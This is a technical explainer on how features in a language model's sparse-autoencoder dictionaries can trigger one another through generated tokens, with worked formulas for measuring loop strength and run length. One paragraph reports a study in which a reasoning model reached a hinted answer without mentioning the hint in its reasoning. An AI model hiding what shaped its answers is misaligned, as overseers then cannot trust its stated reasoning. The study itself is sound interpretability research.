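# Feedback loops between a language model's internal features during text generation

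## How a model's own output becomes its next input

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text. To generate an answer, software runs the network, picks a piece based on those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Chatbots write everything this way, so each piece of output becomes part of the next input.

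A feedback loop can form when an internal state makes a certain word likely, the word is added to the text, and on the next step the word brings back the same state, or a different state that leads back to the first. These loops may explain some familiar failures, such as a model repeating one sentence endlessly or sliding into another persona over a long conversation. There are other serious explanations, and telling them apart requires knowing something about what happens inside one step and what passes from that step to the next.

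### Two steps of generation

The unit of text is the token, usually a word or part of one. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses a story that opens "Billy woke up in a" to show how much can depend on one word.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each position separately. Both blocks add their results to a running vector for that position, called the residual stream. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. At the last position, a final matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. One run from tokens to logits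 is called a forward pass.

Logits become probabilities through the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with invented logits of 3 for "hotel", 2 for "hospital" and 1 for "spaceship". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, "hotel" rises to 87% and "spaceship" falls to under 2%. At 2, the probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19%. A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding, and it always produces the same text from the same prompt.

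If the model samples "spaceship", the second forward pass starts from "Billy woke up in a spaceship". The vector for "spaceship" is the same as if a person had typed the word, and it does not include the word's 9% probability. The activations at the new position differ from those that "hotel" would have produced, and the logits of words like "orbiting" and "airlock" increase.

### Features and their two sides

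Testing whether a state recurs requires a way to describe states. Single neurons describe them poorly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. Such a direction is a feature if it responds to something recognisable in the text and affects what the model predicts next.

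A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, only two layers deep, that searches for these directions. It learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is on this token, and b is a constant. The encoder, the first half of the network, computes each fᵢ(x) as a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, and sets negative results to zero. The decoder, the second half, contains the directions. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total activity, and the penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

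The method also works on large models, though it loses some information. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model at the time, using dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A feedback loop that ran through the unexplained part, which could be up to 35%, would not show up in the features.

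The SAE is trained on the model's activations, not its predictions, so what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output need separate evidence. Bricken and colleagues collected both for a feature tied to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was highly active. To approximate the feature's effect on every logit, they multiplied its direction by the model's later weights, and the tokens it raised most were pieces of Arabic characters. They then ablated the feature by setting it to zero and running the rest of the model as usual, which made the Arabic tokens less likely. The feature therefore responds to Arabic script and makes more Arabic script likely, which is enough to form a loop with a single feature. The one-layer model contains several such loops.

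In deeper models, different features often recognise the current token and promote the next one. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as a pair of an encoder column, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder row, which writes into it. They compared the encoder column with the model's input vectors for each token and the decoder row with the model's output weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, features in the early layers matched coherent groups of input tokens, but such matches had almost disappeared after the first third of the network. The share of features that matched output tokens began near zero and passed 50% at the last layer. In two of Google's Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features had a coherent set of output tokens, though that share depends on cut-offs Liu and Deng chose. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing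 a feature with such a set changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did. A loop in a large model therefore probably passes through several features within each forward pass, with an early one that recognises the current token and a late one that promotes the next.

### Two routes from one step to the next

Suppose a spaceflight feature is already weakly active on the word "a" in Billy's story, perhaps because of the book's title. The feature can influence later steps in two ways.

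One way a feature can affect later features is through the text channel. A spaceflight feature raises the logit of "spaceship", and if the sampler draws that word, the word activates features at the next position. If the sampler draws "hotel" instead, this route carries no information about spaceflight.

The other route is attention. At each position the model computes a key, which determines how strongly later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Adding tokens to the end of a text does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so software stores these in an attention cache (or KV cache) and computes only the newest position at each step. The spaceflight feature affects the keys and values stored for "a" in the layers above the feature, and every later position can use them regardless of which word came next.

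Some researchers would object to counting the cache as a second route. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) describe generation as S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = S₍ₖ₎ ⊕ M(S₍ₖ₎), where S₍ₖ₎ is the text so far, M is the model, and ⊕ appends the model's one new token. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add a single word to a whiteboard before each reset. On their account, only the tokens persist. The cache just saves computation, since running the model over the same text would rebuild a deleted cache unchanged.

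That is correct for a model nobody has tampered with, but it leaves open whether an influence travels through the text or through the cache. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested the cache separately. They added a direction for a concept, such as "death" or "programming", to the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it built the cache for a fixed opening exchange. Then they removed the direction and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The text was identical with and without the injection. When the prompt explained how such information might travel, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the explanation, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the model had to pick the concept from a list, some prompts led it to identify "programming" almost perfectly but never "cats" or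 "bread". These results show that information can travel through the cache, but the injections were strong and artificial, so they do not show how much ordinary features send this way. *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* reports a related effect in Claude: the model disowned an out-of-place word that experimenters had put into its answer, unless they had also injected the word's concept into its earlier activations.

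The text channel carries far less information than the cache. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, estimates that one sampled token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, while the vector it came from takes up more than 40,000 bits of storage. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar gap. The storage figure is only an upper limit, because nobody knows how much of those 40,000 bits a model uses. Still, the sampled token doesn't record the other candidates or their probabilities. Some experimental models avoid this loss. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes one design, Coconut, which at some steps feeds the final vector straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so those steps have no text channel.

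In practice, most tokens carry much less than 15 bits. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, over more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote on competition mathematics at temperature 1. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when the choice is split evenly between two tokens. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The tokens in that fifth were mostly words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the argument could change direction.

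The randomness is concentrated at a minority of positions, where it can greatly affect the text that follows. Bigelow and colleagues took one answer from GPT-3.5, replaced each token in turn with every reasonably likely alternative, and sampled a batch of new continuations from each replacement. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely final answer until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended in a wrong one, Mia Sara. A feedback loop that depends on the generated text can continue only if the tokens sampled in each cycle don't disrupt it.

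### Training with and without the model's own output

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses text that already exists. At each position the model receives the true preceding tokens and learns to give the true next token a higher probability. If it gives "hotel" a 90% probability and the author wrote "spaceship", the next position still receives "spaceship". The corpus may well include text from other models, but the model in training never receives its own predictions as input. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the real tokens before it, so maximising it never requires sampling from the model.

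Pretraining treats the activation and text routes differently. An error at a late position sends a training signal back through attention to earlier activations, so the model can learn to compute things early that help with later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured this effect by cutting the backward signal. On an artificial task built to reward preparation, models trained without the signal did little better than always answering zero, while ordinary models came close to solving the task. On natural language, cutting the signal hurt a small model like GPT-2 only slightly, but the effect grew with model size and became noticeable at 2.8 billion parameters. Plans held in activations are therefore a plausible alternative to a loop through the text, especially in larger models. Pretraining sends no such signal through the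 text, because the model's choice of token never changes what comes next.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, where a model continues real text, and generation, where it continues its own output. The worry is that one error produces an unfamiliar context, which leads to more errors. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) concludes that errors do accumulate in models trained this way. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested a model on 100-token openings made of real text, the model's own samples, real text with the words shuffled, or random tokens, and the model wrote fairly good continuations even of the shuffled text. The comparison relied on reading samples from a model trained on Wikipedia articles, so it is weak evidence about modern systems, but it does show that unfamiliar input need not cause further errors. Exposure bias also differs from a feature loop, because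 a model can accumulate errors without returning to an earlier state, and it can loop while writing entirely correct text.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own rollouts, the complete texts it generates. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call this on-policy learning and contrast it with off-policy methods, which use text from other sources and include ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. Only on-policy learning directly corrects errors that arise after the model's own earlier choices. In GRPO, a common algorithm described by Wang and colleagues, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the spread of the scores, and applies the result to every token of that answer, so a token that helped only through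 its effect twenty steps later gets the same credit as the final line.

Bricken and colleagues suggest in a footnote that pretraining does not train features to work together by triggering one another through the text a model generates. Such features fit together because human text has the same patterns. Reinforcement learning, however, could adapt them to each other. This is an untested conjecture, but it gives a reason to expect different loops in a pretrained model and in one that has gone through reinforcement learning.

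### Behaviour that needs more than one pass

*Thought Anchors* (2025) observes that research on the inner workings of models has often focused on a single forward pass. Within one pass, cause and effect run only from tokens to logits. A feedback loop through the text needs at least two passes, with a sampler between them.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of evidence across passes. The researchers had a reasoning model answer multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint in the prompt, and kept 40 chains of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each chain to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 endings. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint could not have contributed to the new cache,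 so the written words alone must have carried its influence. The experiment shows this influence passing forward through the text, but it does not show a feature causing itself to become active again.

Which behaviours appear only across multiple forward passes? When a model repeats itself or changes character, how could one tell whether the cause is feedback through its generated text, a plan stored in the cache, a learned error, a distribution that training had already narrowed, or a user who keeps pushing it in the same direction?

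## Loops between features in a one-layer model

The idea that features can trigger one another through a model's output comes from a short section of *Towards Monosemanticity* titled "Finite State Automata". A finite state automaton is an idealised machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another as it reads or writes symbols. Bricken and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their one-layer transformer. One feature made certain tokens more likely, those tokens activated a second feature on the next step, and the second feature made further tokens more likely. A group of features linked in this way is a feature assembly, and it contains a loop if a path through it returns to an earlier feature.

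*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* estimates that this tiny transformer had about 13 million parameters, only about 200,000 of them outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. It was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes scientific papers, code and chat logs.

Loops are easier to study in this model than in a large one because a feature can influence later steps only through the generated text. The features are in the MLP, which comes after the attention block and is followed only by the conversion to logits. The attention cache holds only information about the tokens and their positions, which the model computes before any MLP feature becomes active. A feature therefore cannot influence later steps through the cache, which rules out plans stored there by earlier features.

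### From promoted tokens to the next feature

To draw the arrows in such an assembly, an analyst starts with one feature and works out which tokens it promotes. In a one-layer model this takes a single chain of multiplications:

vᵢ = dᵢ W_down π L W_unembed

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, W_down holds the output weights of the MLP, and W_unembed converts the output to logits. In the middle, π subtracts the mean and L rescales, which together approximate a normalisation step. The result, vᵢ, has one logit weight for every token in the vocabulary. Most are close to zero, and the tokens that matter have the largest weights.

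Next, the analyst finds which features those tokens activate by running the model and the sparse autoencoder on text that contains them. The text must provide the right context, because "<" activates one feature in a web page and another in a chat log. The analyst then draws an arrow from the starting feature to the one the tokens activate and repeats the procedure from there.

An arrow from one feature to another should be based only on tokens whose logit weights stand out. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and compared its features with those of the first. Both models had a feature for "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, and both features promoted the full stop that follows it. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated across the whole vocabulary. The full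 stop had a large weight in both, but the other weights were interference from unrelated features, so an arrow based on a token with a middling weight would be meaningless.

### The assemblies

The simplest loop is a single self-exciting feature, which raises the probability of tokens that activate it again. One example is the model's feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This feature makes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA" more likely, and both are plausible continuations of a base64 string. If the model generates one of them, the token activates the feature again on the next step.

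Programmers often write constant names in capitals joined by underscores, as in ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Two features cover this pattern. One is active on the capitalised pieces and promotes underscores, while the other is active on underscores and promotes capitalised pieces. Neither excites itself directly in this diagram, but together they can make the model continue a name piece by piece.

Some pairs exist only because of how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, handles rare characters. A computer stores a Tamil character as three bytes, which the tokenizer usually splits into a two-byte prefix that roughly identifies the Tamil block of the character table and a one-byte suffix that picks out the character within it. The character ண, for example, becomes \xe0\xae followed by \xa3. One feature in such a pair is active on prefixes and promotes suffixes, and the other does the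 reverse, so the model alternates between them while it writes Tamil.

Chinese is less regular because many common characters have their own token, while others are split into a prefix and a suffix. After a single-token character or a suffix, the model can write either another single-token character or a prefix. One feature responds to single-token characters and suffixes, and promotes single-token characters and prefixes. A second feature responds to prefixes and promotes suffixes. The first feature can therefore excite itself through a run of single-token characters, or excite the second feature through a prefix, which then excites the first again through a suffix.

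The Arabic feature described earlier is partly a case of this kind. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature is usually active only on the second. The tokens it promotes most include \xd8 and \xd9, which are common first halves, and a different feature is active on those. The loop can therefore take two tokens to return to the Arabic feature, although the feature seems to excite itself if one thinks of it as "Arabic script".

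The loop for HTML, the markup language of web pages, needs four features. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) lists the main path. In its labels, A stands for the transformer, 0 stands for the smallest dictionary, and the last number identifies the feature.

| Feature | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/20 | the opening of a tag | tag names |
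| A/0/0 | tag names | the close of a tag |
| A/0/30 | the close of a tag | whitespace |
| A/0/494 | whitespace | the opening of a new tag |

One pass through the table produces text like `<div>`, a line break, two tabs and then the `<` of `<span>`. The diagram is incomplete because after a tag name the model may also write an attribute such as `href`, which introduces a link address, and the 512 features don't describe what happens next.

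A separate set of four features handles logs of Internet Relay Chat, an old chat system. It would produce lines such as `<nickonia_> lol ubuntu ;)`, with a nickname in angle brackets followed by a message. Both sets involve the tokens "<" and ">", and the surrounding text determines which features those tokens activate.

A real automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the next symbol, whereas the transformer computes its features afresh at each position from all the text in view. If a prompt contains five hundred tokens of HTML, those tokens help activate HTML features at every later step, whatever the model wrote last. The text may therefore stay in HTML because of the prompt, with the loop adding little, and the arrows alone are not enough to tell the prompt's effect from the loop's.

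The last example is a chain of features with no loop. Many open-source licences disclaim any warranty of "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE". In one of the larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a sequence of features that reproduces part of this phrase, each promoting the token that activates the next. These features were close to binary and responded to very specific situations. Like the HTML system, the chain depends on the text channel, but it runs once and stops. Reciting a memorised passage can therefore look like a sequence of features triggering one another without feeding back to an earlier one.

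### Features that did not learn to cooperate

Interpretability researchers call a set of components connected by weights within a forward pass a "circuit". Training sends an error signal back through those connections, so the components adapt to one another. Bricken and colleagues say that their assemblies are not circuits in this sense. The connection between two features in an assembly is a token, and pretraining never feeds the model its own tokens. The feature for capitals learned to promote underscores, and the underscore feature learned to promote capitals, because both learned from source code in which programmers write constants in capitals joined by underscores.

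The argument is especially strong for a one-layer model, where an error at a later position cannot send a signal back to an MLP feature at an earlier one because no MLP output enters the cache. Deeper models have such a path, as experiments by Wu, Morris and Levine showed, so their features could adapt across positions to some extent even in pretraining. That adaptation would still run through the cache and not through the model's own choice of token.

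Reinforcement learning removes this obstacle and might produce the cooperating features that Bricken and colleagues conjecture. Suppose one feature occasionally leads the model to write "check", and "check" activates a second feature that makes the model redo a calculation. If answers containing this sequence earn more reward, training will raise the probability of "check" in that situation and favour what the second feature does after it. The two features could become tightly linked even if the sequence is rare in human writing.

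The transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied was only pretrained, so studying it cannot show whether reinforcement learning strengthens links between features beyond what patterns in human text can explain. Testing this directly would require mapping the links in one model before and after reinforcement learning and comparing their strength.

### How the dictionary changes the diagram

Nearly all of these diagrams use the dictionary of 512 features, the smallest that Bricken and colleagues trained. In a larger dictionary, several narrower features replace one broad feature, a change they call feature splitting. For example, the dictionary of 512 has one feature specific to base64, the dictionary of 4,096 has three, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more.

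Splitting a feature into several can change whether it excites itself. The smaller dictionary has one base64 feature that covers the whole string and excites itself. The middle dictionary has three, of which one prefers letters, one prefers digits, and one responds to strings that encode ordinary text. The digit feature promotes much the same tokens as the letter feature but gives other digits much lower weights. This is because the tokenizer would have merged an 8 followed by a 9 into the single token "89", so a lone 8 is evidence that the next token is not a digit. The digit feature therefore mostly leads to other base64 features rather than back to itself.

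Other features split by the subject of the text. The small dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes generic words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384 features, a feature for "the" in machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Features can also merge as the dictionary grows, so the splits do not form a neat tree. One broad loop may become several narrow ones with connections between them, and an analyst cannot get the detailed diagram just by subdividing each node of the simple one.

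Bricken and colleagues don't consider this a fatal problem. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would converge on an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize. If so, the HTML diagram is a low-resolution map, and its exact number of nodes matters less than it seems to. Anthropic's researchers are more cautious in a later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They had found interpretable features in both earlier experiments and their new work, but no clear evidence that these were the "true features" or that they had found all of them.

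Later work gives reasons to doubt that any dictionary size is the right one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and a feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures". It also describes a toy world of objects with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent this world with six features, one for each colour and shape, and two are active at a time. A larger dictionary can use nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one is active at a time. Only the nine features resemble the states of an automaton, which is in one state at a time.

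A small dictionary can also miss a node. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A feature for the word "with" was nearly identical in both, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the directions are the same. A feature for "make sure" existed only in the larger dictionary, and its closest match in the smaller one had a similarity of 0.35. A diagram built from the smaller dictionary would therefore have a gap in any loop that passes through "make sure".

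In automata theory, two openings lead to the same state if exactly the same endings can complete them, so the language determines the smallest possible number of states. By a similar rule, letters and digits in base64 should be separate states, because different tokens can follow them. But the rule doesn't transfer cleanly to language models. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses automata as an analogy, notes that the corresponding relations in a language model are continuous and spread over many components. Two contexts almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so counting states requires choosing how much difference to tolerate.

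*Codebook Features* (2023) describes models that learned to continue sequences from an artificial finite-state machine, so the correct number of states was known. The models' internal states were discrete codes. Some codes were active in only one state of the machine, but this became less common in the higher layers. States that shared a code had much more similar next-token distributions than random pairs did. This suggests that, near the output, a network may group contexts by what should follow them and drop other distinctions. The one-layer model's only MLP is right next to the output, so its features may well group contexts the same way.

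Claims about a loop are safest when they hold in more than one dictionary. The claim that base64 text makes more base64 text likely holds at all three dictionary sizes, but the claim that a particular feature excites itself may hold at only one. An analyst should therefore repeat the search with a second dictionary before relying on a claim of the second kind.

### Which links experiments tested

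An arrow means that the first feature makes a token more likely and that this token activates the second feature. Bricken and colleagues have good evidence for the first part in many individual cases. Besides computing logit weights, they ablated features on existing text and published the resulting changes in token probabilities in an online interface. The ablations matter because a logit weight may be too small to affect the output, or the feature may be active only where other features already make the token extremely unlikely.

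The second claim is easier to check, because running the model on a token shows which features respond, but it is weaker evidence of what the model has learned. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights, destroying what it had learned, and trained a new dictionary on the result, the dictionary still contained many features that responded to a single token. The features' effects on the output did depend on training. Claude had to use a description of a feature to distinguish the tokens that the feature promoted from random ones. It was right 74% of the time for features of the trained model, 58% for single neurons, and close to the 50% expected from guessing for features of the shuffled model.

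The experimenters also sampled text while holding a feature at a high value. They prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue with more numbers. With the Arabic feature held at its maximum, it wrote Arabic script instead. This confirms that the feature affects the output, but not that there is a loop, because the experimenters kept the feature active no matter what the model wrote. To test for a loop, they would have had to activate the feature once, stop intervening, and check whether the generated tokens kept it active.

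The automata analysis reports no intervention on a link between two features, and the lines of HTML and chat are examples of what the systems might generate. Bricken's 2025 thesis repeats the account without adding such an intervention. The evidence for the arrows therefore consists of weights, activations in existing text and separate tests of individual features.

Because the text channel is the only route in this model, the two halves of an arrow form a causal path if both hold. How much that path contributes is unknown. A token also affects the next prediction directly, through the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, where the model can learn that capitals tend to follow underscores. Attention contributes too. The loop could therefore be real but unnecessary, and the model might go on writing ARRAY_MAX_VALUE with both features removed. Even the dictionary with 4,096 features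 recovered only 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, so features it missed could also contribute.

### Attempts in larger models

Few researchers have tried to repeat the analysis. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained a sparse autoencoder on another one-layer model and confirmed the core results. His summary, published alongside the original paper, describes individual features, such as one for words in title case, but not assemblies. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* is by a member of a team that had independently studied two Pythia models, with 6 and 24 layers. That team looked for connections between features in different layers. The comparison lists connections across token positions among the things that only Anthropic had checked, and gives the capitals-and-underscores pair as an example.

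Later studies with similar diagrams mostly do not measure feedback through generated text. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) connects features in adjacent layers of one forward pass, so none of its arrows represents an effect that passes through a sampled token. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) draws one graph for each of several selected features from the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small. The nodes are tokens that often appear near the feature's strongest activations, and an edge joins two tokens that often appear together there. The edges have no direction and the text comes from a corpus, so the graph cannot show whether a feature caused itself to activate again.

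Predictions have been more successful for each half of an arrow, from feature to token or from token to feature, than for the whole. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that a single token was enough to activate 76% of the features in the eighth layer of GPT-2. When the study tried to predict which tokens would activate those features, it identified the strongest one in 39% of cases and at least one in 66%. The other 24% of features needed more context, so a list of promoted tokens would not be enough to identify them as the next node.

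Liu and Deng tested the output half by ablating features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Removing a feature with a coherent set of promoted tokens changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features without such a set. One Gemma feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled". To find which features follow it in a loop, researchers would need to have the model generate one of those words and record which features activate next. Liu and Deng note that their ablations test only a feature's effect on the output and cannot confirm what activates it. Nobody appears to have combined the two halves to map loops in a larger model using the original procedure.

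## Defining a loop and measuring its strength

An arrow in a feature diagram shows that a link exists but not how strong it is, and a feature can stay active for hundreds of tokens without any feedback. To tell whether a feedback loop is present, we need a definition that excludes such cases and a measure of how much the loop contributes.

### Patterns that resemble a loop

As with HTML, a long base64 prompt may be enough to keep the base64 feature active. Removing the feature for one step would then change little.

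Two features can also have a common cause. A request for a legal letter may activate one feature for formal wording and another for case citations. If the first usually becomes active a few tokens before the second, the first will seem to trigger the second, but ablating the first would not change the second's activation.

In a chain, such as the one for the memorised licence phrase, ablating an early feature weakens the later ones, but activating the last feature does not reactivate the first.

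Feature i is in a loop through the text if switching it on at one step changes the tokens the model then writes in a way that makes the feature more likely to be active at a later step.

This definition applies to features, so the text itself need not repeat. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) defines a repetition cycle of length n as a text in which, from some point on, every token equals the token n places later. A base64 string can keep the base64 feature active for thousands of tokens without ever meeting that condition. Texts that do meet it can also have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon made Pythia models, a family of open research models, write the same repeated sequences after ordinary text and after prompts that already contained two copies of the sequence. The models' confidence differed between the two cases, as did some of the attention heads that contributed.

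### The effect of a feature one token later

Suppose feature i is active on the last token of a text. To find its effect on feature j one token later, run the model twice on the same text, once as usual and once with feature i ablated at that last token. The effect through the text is:

Eᵢⱼ = Σᵥ [p(v | i on) − p(v | i ablated)] × rⱼ(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The bracketed term is the change in the probability of v, and rⱼ(v) is the chance that feature j is active once v is in the text. When i and j are the same feature, the result measures how strongly the feature excites itself.

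Here is an example with invented numbers. Base64 tokens have a total probability of 0.95 with the base64 feature on and 0.60 without it. The feature is active after 98% of base64 tokens and after 2% of other tokens. Its effect on itself is:

(0.95 − 0.60) × 0.98 + (0.05 − 0.40) × 0.02 = 0.35 × 0.96 = 0.336

The feature is active on the next token 93.2% of the time if it is active now, and 59.6% of the time if it is not. The difference of 33.6 percentage points is the feedback, and the 59.6% comes from everything else, including the prompt.

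A stronger prompt would shrink the effect. If it gave base64 tokens a probability of 0.94 even without the feature, the effect would be 0.01 × 0.96, or about 0.01. The output would look the same and the feature would be active just as often, but the loop would contribute almost nothing. The measured effect therefore applies to a feature in a particular context, and a general claim about the feature requires an average over many.

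The analyst can compute the two probabilities from the logits, so this half of the measurement needs no sampling. For the other half, the analyst appends a token, runs the model again and records whether feature j is active. Because the network is deterministic, the feature is either active or inactive in a single context. A value such as 0.98 is an average over contexts, or over tokens of the same kind.

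In a deep model, the effect of ablating a feature depends on which tokens it is ablated on. Bricken and colleagues set a feature to zero on every token of a text at once. In their one-layer transformer, this changes the next prediction exactly as much as ablating the feature on the last token alone. In a deeper model, it would also remove whatever the feature had stored in the cache at earlier tokens. When full ablation took too much compute, they multiplied a feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that came next in the data. This product is a quick way to rank possible links, but it ignores the softmax denominator and so does not give a change in probability.

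Deep models have a further complication, since the feature's influence on the cache may change how feature j responds to the same token. The total change then has two parts:

Σᵥ [p_on(v) − p_off(v)] × r_off(v) + Σᵥ p_on(v) × [r_on(v) − r_off(v)]

"On" and "off" refer to feature i. The first part is the effect of writing different tokens, with the response to each token held fixed. The second part is the effect of responding differently to the same tokens, and it travels through the cache. Only the first part counts towards a loop through the text.

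### Several features and longer delays

The one-step effects among several features form a matrix, with one row for each feature that acts and one column for each feature it acts on. Suppose the capitals feature raises the chance of the underscore feature by 0.6, and the underscore feature raises the chance of the capitals feature by 0.7. Neither feature excites itself directly, so the diagonal of the matrix is zero. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the effects two tokens later, and each diagonal entry is now 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 because each feature excites itself through the other.

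For a chain, by contrast, every power of the matrix has a zero diagonal, and all entries are zero once the power is high enough.

A single on/off feature cannot have a one-step effect above 1, because the effect is the difference between two probabilities, but the sum of its effects over all later steps can exceed 1. If the next state depends only on the present one, the effect after k tokens is the one-step effect raised to the power k. For the base64 example, the effects are 0.336, then 0.113, then 0.038, and so on, which add up to 0.336 / (1 − 0.336), or about 0.5 extra active tokens. With a one-step effect of 0.9, the total would be 9.

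With many features, these products can be badly wrong. Suppose a dictionary contains two near-copies of one feature, and each has an effect of 0.6 on itself and on the other. Multiplying the matrix by itself counts the same tokens twice and gives a predicted effect of 1.04 after four steps, but a difference between probabilities can't exceed 1. A second problem is that a token stays in the text, so it can activate a feature ten steps later through attention, without acting through the features active in between. For longer delays, it is therefore better to measure the effect directly by ablating the feature once, generating many continuations with and without that ablation, and comparing how often the feature is active k tokens later.

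Statisticians use similar arithmetic in Hawkes processes, which model events such as earthquakes and financial trades. In a Hawkes process, reviewed in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024), each event raises the rate of later events, and several such processes can excite one another. If each event causes more than one further event on average, the number of events grows without limit. A feature's activity cannot grow this way, because the feature is either on or off at each token. *The Social Dynamics of Language Change in Online Networks* (2016) fitted a Hawkes process to the words people used on Twitter, to estimate who influenced whom. Its influence parameters resemble the effect matrix, but they are estimated from the timing of tweets. Unlike effects measured by ablation, they could therefore reflect a news event that reached two users at different times rather than one user's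 influence on the other.

### Run length with a constant exit probability

Suppose that at each step one token continues a loop with probability 0.95 and another ends it with probability 0.05. The odds of staying in the loop are 19 to 1, and the average run is 1 / 0.05 = 20 tokens, counting the one that ends it. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 they become 19², or 361 to 1, and the average run is 362 tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable token, so it never leaves the loop.

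*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares leaving a loop to a particle eventually being knocked out of a well by random jolts. The gap between the two logits, here ln 19 or about 2.9, corresponds to the height of the barrier, and temperature corresponds to the strength of the jolts. At low temperatures the exit probability is approximately e^(−gap/T), the same form as the Arrhenius law in chemistry. For a loop of several tokens, the probability of completing a cycle is the product of the probabilities of staying in the loop at each token. A repeated 20-token sentence with a 99% chance of staying in the loop at each token has an 18% chance of leaving it in each cycle.

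All of this assumes that only one token can continue the loop, but many different tokens can continue a base64 loop. Suppose 95 tokens continue it, each with probability 0.01, and one token ends it with probability 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the odds of continuing are again 19 to 1. At 0.5, every probability is squared before rescaling, so the odds are 95 × 0.0001 to 0.0025, or 3.8 to 1, and the average run falls to about 5 tokens. Greedy decoding ends the loop immediately because the exit token is the most likely one. So although lowering the temperature lengthens loops that need exact tokens, it can shorten loops that any token of a certain kind can continue.

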